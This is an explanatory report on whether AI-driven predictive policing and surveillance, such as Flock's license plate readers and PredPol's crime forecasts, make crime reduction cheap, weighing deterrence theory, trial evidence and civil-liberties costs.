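# Does AI-driven predictive policing and surveillance make crime reduction cheap, and what does it cost in civil liberties?

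## The claim, the technologies and the terms

Predictive policing means using past data to forecast where crime will happen, or who will commit or suffer it, and acting on the forecast. Police departments now combine it with automated surveillance: cameras that read license plates, software that matches faces, microphones that pick up gunfire, and drones. These systems do work that officers once did by hand, such as searching hours of video for one car, and do it for many places at once. The economic argument is that if watching and searching cost almost nothing, police could solve most crimes, and people who expect police to catch them might not offend. The objection is that the same equipment records everybody who passes, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong.

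### The advocates' claim

The boldest version of the claim comes from Garrett Langley, co-founder and chief executive of Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that dominates the American market for license plate readers. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a company profile in which Langley wrote that a company with good people, tools and rules could "not only solve, but eliminate crime." Forbes later reported his prediction that Flock's fixed and airborne cameras would eradicate almost all US crime in less than ten years. Techdirt's *Flock Safety Claims It Can Rid The US Of Crime* reproduced the passage with some scorn. Langley was a little more careful in an interview for *Flock CEO Wants Its Cameras in Every One of America's 17,000 Cities* (Feder, 2026). He described a future in which crime is so hard to get away with "that people just choose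 not to do it," and offered San Francisco as the model.

The theory behind this comes largely from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In the firm's essay *We Can (and Do) Solve Crime*, under the heading "Crime as an information problem," Ulevitch and Immerman (2026) report that Flock's founders asked police chiefs why they did not solve more crimes. The chiefs lacked information, rather than concern or effort, and the most useful information was a clear picture of a car. Ulevitch and Immerman propose making offenders certain that they will be caught. Another a16z essay, *Flock and the Future of Safety in American Cities*, adds that likely capture deters crime more than harsh sentences do, so raising the chance of capture would mean punishing fewer people. Economists have worked out this deterrence model in some detail.

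Both parties have a financial stake in the claim. Langley runs Flock, and a16z led its funding rounds in 2021 and March 2025. Gioino puts Flock's valuation in April 2026 at $8.3 billion and its annual recurring revenue at more than $500 million. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that the company announced the cut on December 2, 2026, amid controversy over police misuse and canceled contracts. A financial stake does not make an argument wrong, but it does mean that many of the success figures in circulation come from a seller. a16z also states in the small print under Ulevitch and Immerman's essay that it has not independently verified information from its portfolio companies.

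### What each technology does

Place-based forecasting uses records of what crimes happened, where and when. Software divides the map into small cells, estimates the chance of a crime in each cell over the next shift or week, and ranks the cells. Commanders then send patrols to the highest-ranked cells. The method relies on recorded crime clustering in hot spots, small areas that hold a large share of a city's total. Person-based forecasting ranks people by the chance that they will shoot someone or become a victim, using data such as arrests, past injuries and known associates. People with high scores may receive a visit from a social worker, a police warning or closer surveillance.

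Both kinds of forecast are based on police records, which include only some of the crime that occurs. This can create a feedback loop in which police go to a place because of a forecast, record more crime there, and so add records that reinforce the forecast.

*Automated License Plate Recognition*, an assessment on the US Justice Department's site, explains that a plate reader photographs a passing vehicle, converts the plate image to text, checks the text against a database and alerts officers to a match, all within seconds. Older models relied on infrared light reflecting off the plate's coating, so a driver could evade them by removing the plate. According to a16z, Flock's software also records 24 characteristics of the vehicle itself, including make, model, color, roof racks and bumper stickers, which the company calls a "vehicle signature."

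One way police use these records is to check them against a hot list of wanted plates or people, which triggers an alert when a camera detects a match. According to an ACLU report on Flock, the company runs every plate against state police lists and the FBI's main criminal database, and private camera owners can add their own lists. Langley said in 2020 that the FBI partnership covered about 250,000 wanted vehicles.

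The other use is searching past records. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, investigators had only a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. Gioino reports that Providence police searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras for that description and found that the car had passed 14 times. This gave them the plate, and they learned that the car was a rental. The search could work only because the system had also kept records of every other car that passed the cameras. A system's retention period is how long it keeps data before deleting it. Flock's standard is 30 days, and in August 2026 the company began recommending seven, but each customer's contract sets the actual period.

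Linking the cameras gives the system its reach. Police departments can share their cameras with one another, so an officer in one town may search cameras across thousands of jurisdictions. Hotels, shops and homeowners' associations can also share their feeds with local police.

Facial recognition also comes in two forms. After a crime, investigators may have software compare a still from a video with a collection of photographs, such as jail bookings, to find possible names. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. American police routinely use facial recognition after a crime but have mostly avoided the live form, according to WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* The exception is Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by a former police officer. It draws on more than 5,000 cameras on private property,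 about 200 of which can match faces live against hot lists of roughly 250 people. Some of those people are wanted by federal, state or local agencies, and the founder added others on his own initiative.

Software can follow a person without using their face. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) describes Track, a tool from Veritone that identifies people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. Because Track uses no biometric data, most laws restricting facial recognition don't apply to it.

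Gunshot detection uses networked microphones. Software compares when a bang reached several of them, works out where it came from, and alerts police whether or not anyone has called 911. Drones let police see a scene sooner. *AI Startup Flock Thinks It Can Eliminate All Crime In America*, a Forbes profile reposted by HSToday, describes a police lieutenant in Dunwoody, Georgia, pressing a button to send a drone from the station roof to a mall where a caller has reported a shoplifter. In Elk Grove, California, a16z says drones reach the scene of a 911 call in 68 seconds, compared with an earlier departmental average of seven and a half minutes.

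Natural-language search lets an officer find video by typing a description in ordinary words. The a16z essay describes a caller who reported an attempted homicide but could say only that the suspect wore white Converse sneakers. An operator typed that into FreeForm, Flock's search tool, found a person on a nearby camera and sent the video to an officer, who made an arrest, all in seventeen minutes. Gioino quotes Langley describing his technology as taking a static picture of a car and reading its plate, which is hard to reconcile with FreeForm's ability to search for people by their clothing. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media that found hundreds of searches for people, such as "person on skateboard," some of which mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

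The campaign group S.T.O.P. (2026), citing the magazine WIRED, objects to a newer Flock platform, still in testing with some police departments, that flags drivers' associates and tracks patterns of movement. This begins to merge plate reading with person-based forecasting, because the software identifies possible suspects, whereas earlier software looked for cars that police already wanted.

### Scale and price

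Flock told Axios that it had more than 120,000 cameras across the country (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, which opposes the company, found 123,638 in service in a researcher's dataset, along with 15,807 acoustic sensors. Volunteers at a separate mapping project had located 133,607 plate readers of all makes by August 2026, about 82% of them Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). Sources differ more on how many places have Flock cameras. Gioino gives more than 5,000 communities, while Langley told Feder 7,000 cities.

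Low prices explain much of this spread. According to a16z, one older installation cost about $50,000 because crews had to dig trenches for power and fiber and the cameras needed special infrared hardware. Langley and a colleague built their prototype from an Android phone, a solar panel and a battery for less than $1,000. Flock then sold subscriptions at $2,000 to $3,000 per camera per year. An undated trade listing, *Wireless, Solar-powered, ALPR Cameras*, gives a price of $2,000, including installation, maintenance, the cellular connection and the pole. Under a December 2025 contract, *Revised Scope of Work* (2025), 36 readers cost $112,000 a year before tax, or about $3,100 each.

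The $50,000 is paid once and the subscription every year, so at $3,000 a year a customer would take almost 17 years to spend as much. On a16z's numbers, the saving is still very large. But $50,000 looks like the top of the old range. An undated article in Police Magazine priced a camera at a neighborhood gate at about $11,000, plus $7,000 for a processor. The total of $18,000 would pay for six years of subscription. A 2003 entry in a U.S. Department of Transportation cost database gives $32,000 for equipment that appears to cover three toll lanes. Both figures may leave out most of the cost of digging. The newer cameras can also carry extra charges. A Flock document in the records of the City of Everett, Washington, lists $5,000 per camera where a site needs a special roadside pole, and $800 to replace a lost, stolen or damaged device.

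The price of getting started has certainly fallen. A homeowners' association can approve $3,000 at a monthly meeting. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit, has fallen for some units but not for others. Another database search costs very little, but hiring another detective to follow up the results has not become cheaper.

### Four questions in one

People who argue over whether the technology "works" are often answering different questions.

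One question is whether the technology produces leads, meaning plates, names or locations that an investigator did not have before. Flock told Axios that it aided about a million police investigations in a year, which is a claim about leads.

The clearance rate is the share of recorded crimes that police close, usually by an arrest. A good lead may fail to close a case because no officer is available to pursue it or no witness can confirm it, and some leads point to suspects police would have found anyway. To learn whether cameras raise the clearance rate, researchers need to know how many cases police would have closed without them.

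Crime reduction here means offenses that never happen because would-be offenders are deterred or already in custody. The main complication is displacement, in which crime moves to another place, time, method or type when police guard one target. According to the a16z essay itself, crime in Oakland went up when San Francisco adopted Flock, as criminals crossed the city line. The reverse also occurs, with crime falling near the guarded place as well as in it, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

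The subscription price is easy to count, but a full account of whether AI-driven policing and surveillance is cheap also includes staff time, false alarms, wrongful stops, lawsuits and misuse by officers. It also includes a harm that no city budget records, the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity, such as going to a protest or a clinic, because they think someone may be watching.

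A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The commentator Richard Hanania, who favors the cameras, argues that they probably explain the recent fall in American crime, and he begins with the company's own estimates of how many crimes they help to solve. Those estimates concern leads and clearance. The whole economic argument depends on the further claim that solving more crimes reduces crime.

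The main critics of plate readers seldom deny that the cameras produce leads. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian public-interest law firm, objects that police search the records without a warrant based on probable cause, and that departments cannot be trusted to audit themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also wants a warrant for searches of past movements. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) adds that a vendor should not decide how much privacy people get, since it can reverse its own reforms whenever customers threaten to leave. The American Civil Liberties Union of Maine objects that Flock Safety logs every passing vehicle in a vast nationwide database that police can use to track people. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that local camera grids merge into national monitoring, and says officers have already used location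 databases to stalk former partners. Flock replies in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) that its cameras take still images at fixed points and do not compile a running file of anyone's movements.

### Trials and comparison studies

Evidence on crime reduction comes mainly in two forms. The first is the randomized trial, in which researchers use chance to decide who gets the technology. They might list 40 hot spots and toss a coin for each to decide whether it gets forecast-guided patrols or ordinary policing. With enough places, the two groups will be much alike in everything else, including things nobody measured, so if crime later differs by more than luck would explain, the patrols are probably the cause.

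A comparison study compares places that chose the technology with places that did not, usually by looking at how much crime changed in each. Suppose burglaries fall from 1,000 to 800 in a city with cameras, and from 1,000 to 900 in similar cities without them. The estimated effect is the difference between the two declines, or 100 fewer burglaries. This estimate is right only if burglaries would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the cameras, which is doubtful for two reasons. Cities tend to buy cameras after a bad year, and bad years tend to be followed by better ones even without new cameras. Cities also buy several things at once. San Francisco's plate readers arrived with drones and, by a16z's own account, a change in prosecution and political will, and a simple before-and-after figure cannot separate their effects.

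Trials have their own weaknesses. They are often small, so chance can hide a real effect, and a result from one city's patrols may not hold in another's. They are also harder to run for some tools than for others. Researchers can easily assign patrol routes at random, but a camera network films cars from everywhere, and a driver who fears the cameras on one street may also behave differently on the next street without them, which makes the two streets hard to compare.

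## Why a higher chance of being caught could make crime reduction cheap

The economic case for cheap surveillance rests on a theory of why people offend. Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, published it in 1968, and it appears again in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort on something else. On this view, criminals can have the same motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

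In its simplest form, a person offends when

G > p × S

where G is the gain from the offense, p is the chance of punishment as the offender perceives it, and S is what the punishment would cost the offender, including lost earnings, freedom and reputation. Nagin, Solow and Lum, in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, use a fuller version. They split p into the chance of arrest and the chance of punishment after arrest, and they also subtract costs that have nothing to do with the law, such as a victim who fights back.

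Suppose the punishment S is equivalent to a loss of $15,000, and the gains from criminal opportunities in a town range evenly from $0 to $3,000. If would-be offenders put the chance of punishment p at 8%, the expected punishment is $1,200, so they take the 60% of opportunities worth more than that. If p rises to 10%, the expected punishment rises to $1,500 and they take only 50%. Offenses fall by one sixth, even though nine in ten offenders still escape punishment.

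| Chance of punishment (p) | Gain needed to offend | Offenses per 1,000 opportunities | Punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $1,200 | 600 | 48 |
| 10% | $1,500 | 500 | 50 |
| 16% | $2,400 | 200 | 32 |
| 20% | $3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last column bears on a16z's claim that a higher chance of capture means punishing fewer people. In this example, the step from 8% to 10% slightly increases the number of punishments, and only larger steps reduce it. That step raises p by 25%, so offenses would have to fall by more than 20% for punishments to fall. The claim therefore depends on how strongly crime responds to p, which economists express as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1% change in p. The elasticity is about -0.67 around the starting point of this example.

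### Certainty and severity

In the formula, raising the punishment has the same effect as raising the chance of being caught by the same proportion. Raising S by a quarter, to $18,750, would also move the threshold to $1,500. Harsher punishment can also look cheaper, because a legislature can lengthen sentences without hiring police. Becker thought this might explain why many governments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished severely but caught few offenders. If offenders respond more to p than to S, his model implies that on balance they like taking risks.

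Criminologists have simpler explanations. In *Deterrence*, Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University points out that arrest alone can make family and friends think less of a person, whatever the sentence. He also argues that each year added to an already long sentence deters less than the year before. In Florida, researchers found almost no drop in offending when people turned 18 and faced adult penalties. In California, people one conviction away from a "third strike" sentence of 25 years or more did have arrest rates about 20% lower than a similar group, but the cost of imprisoning people for that long probably far exceeded the benefit. McCrary notes that a person who barely thinks beyond the present may still respond to a higher chance of arrest, because arrest would come soon, while extra years in prison are far off.

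Nagin's conclusion is narrower than the claim that certain punishment deters crime, because nearly all the evidence concerns arrest, and punishment also requires a charge, a conviction and a sentence. He also distinguishes between police as sentinels, whose presence discourages crime where it might happen, and police as apprehension agents, who find offenders afterwards. He finds good evidence that sentinels deter crime but little that later arrests do, and he doubts that better investigation raises the risk of capture much. This weakens the case for plate readers and video search as deterrents, since they mostly help after a crime. There is also some dispute about whether sentinels deter crime. Blomberg, in *Police and Crime*, lists several studies that run contrary to the finding that policing affects crime.

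### Denmark's DNA database

The best evidence that an investigative tool can deter crime comes from Denmark. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) studied a May 2005 reform that expanded police DNA registration. Before the reform, police registered DNA only from suspects in the most serious crimes, and only when a case needed it. Afterwards, they could register anyone charged with an offense carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged men in the study who entered the database rose from 4% in May to almost 40% in October.

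The date of a charge therefore largely determined whether a man's DNA profile was added to the database, which made inclusion close to random. Anker and colleagues compared men aged 18 to 30 charged in the two years before the reform with those charged in the two years after it took hold. Their data covered 38,674 men and 66,911 charges. They left out the summer of 2005, when short-staffed police departments were slow to stock the sampling kits.

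Registration lowered the chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points from a base of 15.3%, a fall of 42%. The 43% that a16z quotes matches an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do DNA databases deter crime and limit recidivism?* (2019). The effect on convictions within three years was smaller, at 4.7 points from a base of 37.5%, or about 13%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Some of this decline may have occurred because men in the comparison group reoffended and then entered the database themselves.

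A database that helps police catch people should increase convictions even as it deters crime, so Anker and colleagues had to separate the two effects. Because of the laboratory's delay, a DNA match could not have led police to anyone they charged within three weeks of the crime, so a fall in those cases had to come from deterrence. Slower cases reflected both effects. From the difference, they estimated an elasticity of -2.7, meaning that a 1% higher chance of detection cut crime by 2.7%. With that elasticity, crime in the worked example would fall by about 45% instead of one sixth, and the number of punishments would fall too, as a16z predicts.

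Cameras may have a much smaller effect than the DNA database. Every registered man knew about the database because he had given a sample, whereas a driver may never notice a camera on a pole. All the men had already faced a criminal charge, and Anker and colleagues say the result does not extend to the full population. DNA also identifies a person, while a plate reader identifies a car, which someone else may be driving. An offender can evade a plate reader by stealing a plate or going on foot much more easily than he can avoid leaving DNA.

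In *DNA Databases Deter Crime*, Doleac, who co-authored the study that camera advocates cite, considers the loss of privacy from a DNA profile very small compared with that from surveillance cameras. She describes the profile as a string of numbers that identifies a person.

### Where the savings come from

Becker wrote that any given level of enforcement costs less when police and judges are cheaper or when tools such as fingerprinting and "computer control" improve. Most of a camera network's cost is fixed, meaning that a department pays it however much it uses the system, so the average cost of a search falls as use grows. If 100 cameras cost $300,000 a year, each search costs an average of $30 when officers run 10,000 searches and $3 when they run 100,000. The marginal cost of a search is close to zero in both cases.

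Sharing cameras spreads the fixed cost further. If ten departments with 20 cameras each pool them, every department can search 200 cameras while paying for 20, and an eleventh member adds 20 more for all the others. a16z describes the agencies in one county of a million people meeting around a map to see where they still needed cameras. Businesses that share their feeds add coverage that police don't pay for. The gain shrinks with distance, since a burglar's car is far more likely to turn up in the next town than three states away, but every camera in the pool adds to the exposure of ordinary drivers.

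Software that saves officers' time could matter more than a cheap camera, because labor accounts for most police spending. Becker cited a national commission's finding that wages and salaries made up 85% to 90% of police costs in the 1960s. Vendors now sell software for this purpose. Forensic Focus' *CCTV Review Under Pressure* (2026) presents a tool from Semantics 21 that searches street, dashboard and body-camera video for faces and vehicles, and reduces hours of footage to the moments an investigator needs. Officer Media Group's *OFFICER Labs* (2026) covers Assess, a Veritone product that processes thousands of case documents to cut the time analysts spend on them. According to a16z, Flock's software assembles much of a case that an investigator once built from filing cabinets and dozens of browser tabs. These claims come from sellers, an investor and the trade press, and none includes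 a controlled measurement of the hours saved.

Even a large time saving on one task can have a modest effect on the total time a case takes. Suppose a case takes a detective 20 hours, six of them spent watching video. Software that cuts the six hours to one leaves 15, so the detective can handle a third more cases. Software that made video review instantaneous would still leave 14 hours of interviews, warrants, paperwork and court.

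If the savings do raise p enough to deter crime, they extend beyond the police to prisons. Durlauf and Nagin divide the cost of enforcement into the cost of catching people and the cost of imprisoning them, and deterring a crime avoids both. Becker, however, looked for the policy that minimizes the combined cost of crime, enforcement and punishment, rather than for zero crime, and he warned that the cost of raising p could outweigh the gain from deterrence. Cheaper detection justifies a higher p, but not necessarily an attempt to "eliminate crime," as Flock's chief executive has proposed.

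### What a lead still needs

The chance of being caught deters people only to the extent that they perceive it. Tyler (2024) summarizes a large literature in which people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how much they break rules. Carr argues in *Estimating the Crime-Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers* that plate readers cannot deter anyone who does not know about them, and that this may explain why early trials found so little. One trial produced 33 alerts, only 10 of which concerned stolen cars or plates. Word can spread, however. a16z cites a 2022 rap song that warns listeners about Flock cameras, and a Bay Area criminal who said on a podcast that cameras and drones had persuaded him to get a job. These anecdotes show how the perceived risk might change. If it does not, the cameras can still reduce crime by putting active offenders in prison, but deterrence was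 supposed to avoid that expense.

A city also can't use its clearance rate to measure the chance of being caught. According to Nagin and colleagues, the rate covers only crimes that people committed and leaves out the opportunities they passed up because the risk looked too high. In an early draft of research on American DNA databases, Doleac (2012) found that as the databases grew, crime fell, but so did the chance of an arrest in new cases, probably because the mix of crimes had changed. A tool that deters the offenders who are easiest to catch can therefore make the police look worse by lowering their clearance rate.

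a16z cites federal figures showing that victims report only 26.8% of household thefts to the police. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funds criminal justice research, says police often clear fewer than 15% of property crimes. These figures suggest that a thief faces about a 4% chance of arrest at most. Doubling such a small chance looks feasible, which helps the advocates, but cameras that doubled the clearance rate would raise the chance of arrest only to about 8%. Even clearing every reported theft would leave nearly three quarters of thefts without consequences. There is also less room to improve murder clearance than a16z implies. It writes that more than half of murders go unsolved, while Arnold Ventures gives an average clearance rate of 59%.

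After police get a lead, officers still have to act on it, which can be expensive. In Austin in 2026, teenagers with a stolen gun shot four people and stole five vehicles. A Flock camera in Manor, a town twelve miles away, detected their car 38 minutes after Austin police sent out an alert, and officers soon caught two of the suspects. The search for the third involved nearly 200 officers, helicopters and dogs, and lasted into the night. The camera match cost almost nothing, but that search probably cost more than many camera subscriptions.

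Later stages have their own limits. Danish police had to wait up to four weeks for most DNA results, and a case that starts with a plate match may likewise have to wait for a laboratory to examine a gun or a phone. Prosecutors then need time to prepare the case, and courts need time to hear it. If leads double and prosecutors can take only 10% more cases, most of the extra leads will end in a queue or a dropped charge. Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the New York City Police Department, writes in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (2026) that reforms require swamped public servants to do still more, and that hiring enough people would be prohibitively expensive. Detectives and prosecutors with many new leads would face much the same problem, though software may relieve some of the pressure.

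The Danish results complicate the idea that impulsive crime is an exception to Becker's model. A man who throws a punch in a bar has probably not calculated his expected punishment, yet DNA registration cut the chance of a conviction for violence by 63% in the first year, compared with 34% for property crime. Over three years, the estimated elasticities were similar, at -2.7 for violence and -3.2 for property crime. Perhaps a man who knows that police hold his DNA stays away from the bar. A camera at an intersection seems less likely to have that effect on him.

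### The cost of searching the innocent

When a search costs a police department almost nothing, officers will run many that they would have skipped before. Some will help solve crimes, but others will expose the movements of people who have done nothing wrong. Because the department does not bear that harm, it is likely to run too many searches.

Mistakes can also weaken deterrence. In a later lecture, Becker said that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people. In the worked example, a person who stays honest normally expects no punishment, so offending raises their risk from zero to p. If honest people in some neighborhood come to expect a 2% chance of punishment anyway, offending raises their risk only from 2% to 10%. This returns the threshold to $1,200, erasing the entire gain from raising p.

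Real rates of wrongful punishment may be much lower, but the direction of the effect matters when software supplies suspects faster than detectives can check them. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* presents a model in which weaker penalties for wrongful arrest lead to poorer investigations, which reduce deterrence and increase crime. Under some conditions the clearance rate also rises, so a police chief could report better results while crime and false convictions rose.

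## Randomized trials of crime forecasting

There is stronger evidence that visible patrol deters crime than that later arrests do, but patrol is expensive because it consists mostly of officers' time. Forecasting software is supposed to make that time more effective by sending officers where crime is most likely to happen next. The main trials ran between 2011 and 2016, when the products were new. People often conflate their results, which bear on two questions: whether software picks places more accurately than an analyst with a map, and whether crime falls when officers go to those places. The second also depends on what the officers do there.

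### The aftershock model

The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, according to a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a think tank. Its method came from seismology. An earthquake makes further quakes nearby more likely for a while, and some property crimes follow a similar pattern. After one burglary, another becomes more likely in the same place, perhaps because the burglars return or because the place is still easy to burgle.

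Mohler, Short and colleagues set out the model in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015). The software divides a police area into boxes 150 meters on a side, roughly a city block, and estimates the rate of crime in each box:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the same box, and the symbols have these meanings:

- λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in box n at time t.
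- μₙ is the box's steady background rate.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime, i, in that box.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off.
- ω is the speed at which the extra risk fades. The average delay before a follow-on crime is 1/ω days.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, or one every 100 days, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1 per day. A burglary adds θω, or 0.02, which triples the rate to 0.03. After a week the added risk has halved and the rate is about 0.02. After a month the rate is 0.011. A second burglary would add another 0.02 to whatever remained from the first.

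The software estimates these values from the past 365 days of recorded crime, using a procedure called expectation-maximization. It starts with guesses and uses them to divide each crime between background and aftershock. In the example, a second burglary one week after the first would count as about half of each, because both parts of the formula contribute about 0.01 at that moment. The software then recalculates μ, θ and ω from those fractions and repeats both steps until the values settle. In the trials, it did this at four every morning, ranked the boxes and mapped the top 20 for each shift.

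The forecast for each box depends mostly on its background rate. In the example, the quiet box would rank above a box with a steady rate of 0.025 for less than three days after the burglary. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers saw something close to a fixed map of hot spots, with 97% of the software's boxes in the same place the next day and 62% still there after 30 days.

### Software against analysts

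Patrols can distort a test of accuracy, because an officer in the box may prevent the crime the software forecast. Mohler and colleagues therefore scored forecasts that officers were not using. In Kent, England, patrols received neither the software's boxes nor the analyst's. In Southwest, they scored each method on days when officers had the other method's map.

| Area | Crimes inside the software's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes | P-value |
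|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) | 0.03 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) | 0.04 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) | 0.001 |

The P-value is the probability that the software would do at least this much better by chance if the two methods were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the P-value is below 0.05. The software did better in all three places, and its boxes covered little ground, only 0.11% of Maidstone at any one time.

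The analysts may not have been the strongest comparison for the software. Those in Los Angeles placed their boxes where crimes had occurred in the last few days, so only 3% of their boxes were still in place a month later. None of the three analysts in these tests did significantly better than a simple map of the past seven days' crimes. The trial did not include a harder test, such as a count of the past year's crimes in each box, which a department can produce with a spreadsheet. However, Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar model beat maps of long-running homicide hot spots. The software did save labor, since the Los Angeles analysts spent one and a half to two hours a day choosing boxes and the Kent analyst spent three to four.

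A later test of the same product seemed to give a very different result. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts that PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) had made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a recorded crime.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes a test of forecasts made for Plainfield from February 25 to December 18, 2018. The city suited the test because its police had bought the software but said they rarely if ever used it to direct patrols. The reporters counted a forecast as correct if a recorded crime of the predicted type fell within the predicted box and shift. They widened the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, and left out 129 forecasts where an officer had visited the box. Of 5,722 forecasts of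 robbery or aggravated assault, 32 were correct. The software's 10,141 burglary forecasts matched eight of the city's 116 recorded burglaries.

These percentages make the software look worse than it was. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the types that the software forecast, so even perfect forecasts would have had a success rate of about 1.4%, unless several boxes covered the same crime. Mohler and colleagues measured the share of crimes that fell inside a box. By that measure, the software predicted 34 of Plainfield's 336 crimes, or 10%, about the same as in Maidstone. The Markup's method would give the winning forecasts in Southwest a success rate of only about 1%, with 46 crimes in roughly 4,700 boxes.

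Even so, 10% is a poor result for Plainfield, because the city is much smaller than Maidstone and 80 boxes a day covered a far larger share of it. The Markup judged the forecasts only slightly better than picking places on a map at random. The check covered one city and only the crimes that people reported. It also measured only accuracy, while The Markup's earlier work had found that forecasts sent police disproportionately to poorer, Black and Latino neighborhoods.

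Police officers also complained that the forecasts told them little. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. Elgin has since stopped using the software.

### Patrols on random days in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested the effect on crime in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each division's officers either the software's boxes or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor commanders knew about the difference. Officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare. Excluding days when the analyst was absent left 510 days of data across the three divisions.

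People usually quote a 7.4% reduction in burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Mohler and colleagues got this figure by relating each day's crime to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing software days with analyst days. On software days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime (P = 0.02). At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, from a base of about 58. On analyst days, the association was half as strong and could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.36).

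The weakness is that the trial randomized whether officers used the software's map or the analyst's each day, but not how long they patrolled. Officers had less time to spare on days with many calls. If those days also had more crime, crime would be lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols deterred nobody. This bias should be about the same on both kinds of day, so a fairer test is whether the relationship between patrol time and crime was stronger on software days. In the published figures, the difference is only about 0.8 times its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, and it would need to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. A cruder comparison also shows no advantage for the software. The Foothill division recorded 346 crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. These numbers are too small to rule out an advantage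 of a few percent.

Two of the seven authors co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its board of advisors. R Street says this conflict of interest tempers the result. R Street also credits the software with reducing crime in Kent, but the trial there could not have shown this, because Kent's patrols never received the forecasts.

Mohler and colleagues projected savings of $17.3 million a year if the whole Los Angeles department adopted the software. That estimate compares software-guided patrols with no such patrols. By the same method, analyst-guided patrols would save $8.2 million, so the software itself would add about $9 million, but the difference between the two kinds of patrol may be due to chance. Neither estimate includes the cost of the patrols. Officers spent about 17 hours in the targeted areas for each crime prevented.

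### Shreveport and Philadelphia

A 2012 trial by the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested more directly what a forecast adds to ordinary hot spot policing. RAND, a research organization, published its evaluation in 2014. The department built its own model, which used past crime, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season to estimate the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot cell over the next month. It matched six districts by crime level and randomly chose three to receive forecast maps, while the other three used conventional maps of recent offenses. All six ran overtime patrols against property crime.

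From June to December, property crime fell by about 40 offenses per forecast district and 24 per control district compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or with some harm. RAND calculated that a trial of this size could reliably detect an effect only if crime fell by at least 30%.

The forecast districts also departed from the plan. Commanders never held the planned monthly meetings to agree on tactics, and overtime dropped from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400 after August. In two districts under one command, crime fell by 35% relative to their controls during the first four months. This may show what a more determined effort could do, but RAND labels the analysis exploratory, and gaps as large had opened between the forecast and control districts several times in the five years before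 the trial.

RAND estimated that the forecast districts in Shreveport spent 6% to 10% less than the controls, or $13,000 to $20,000 over the seven months. This counts as a saving only if both groups would otherwise have spent the same. The department's analysts had to produce the maps by hand, and RAND did not think they could have kept this up for much more than six months. Some officers, on seeing new maps, said they already knew where the hot spots were.

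*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) took the forecast as given and tested what officers should do with it. The experiment used HunchLab, which could draw on many more inputs than PredPol, including the distance to the nearest school, the density of bus stops, household income and the day of the week. HunchLab builds hundreds of decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones, and converts the result into an expected number of crimes for each 500-foot cell.

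In 2015 the researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, officers heard at roll call which three cells had the highest forecasts and paid attention to them when they could. A second group assigned a marked car to patrol those cells, and a third used plainclothes officers in an unmarked car. The fourth group, the control, carried on as usual without the forecasts. The patrols targeted property crime for eight hours a day over about three months. The researchers then randomly reassigned the districts and repeated the experiment for three months with violent crime.

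With marked cars, property crime was 31% lower than expected during the patrol shift and 40% lower in the eight hours afterwards. The roll-call briefings and unmarked cars produced no meaningful reduction, and no form of patrol reduced violent crime.

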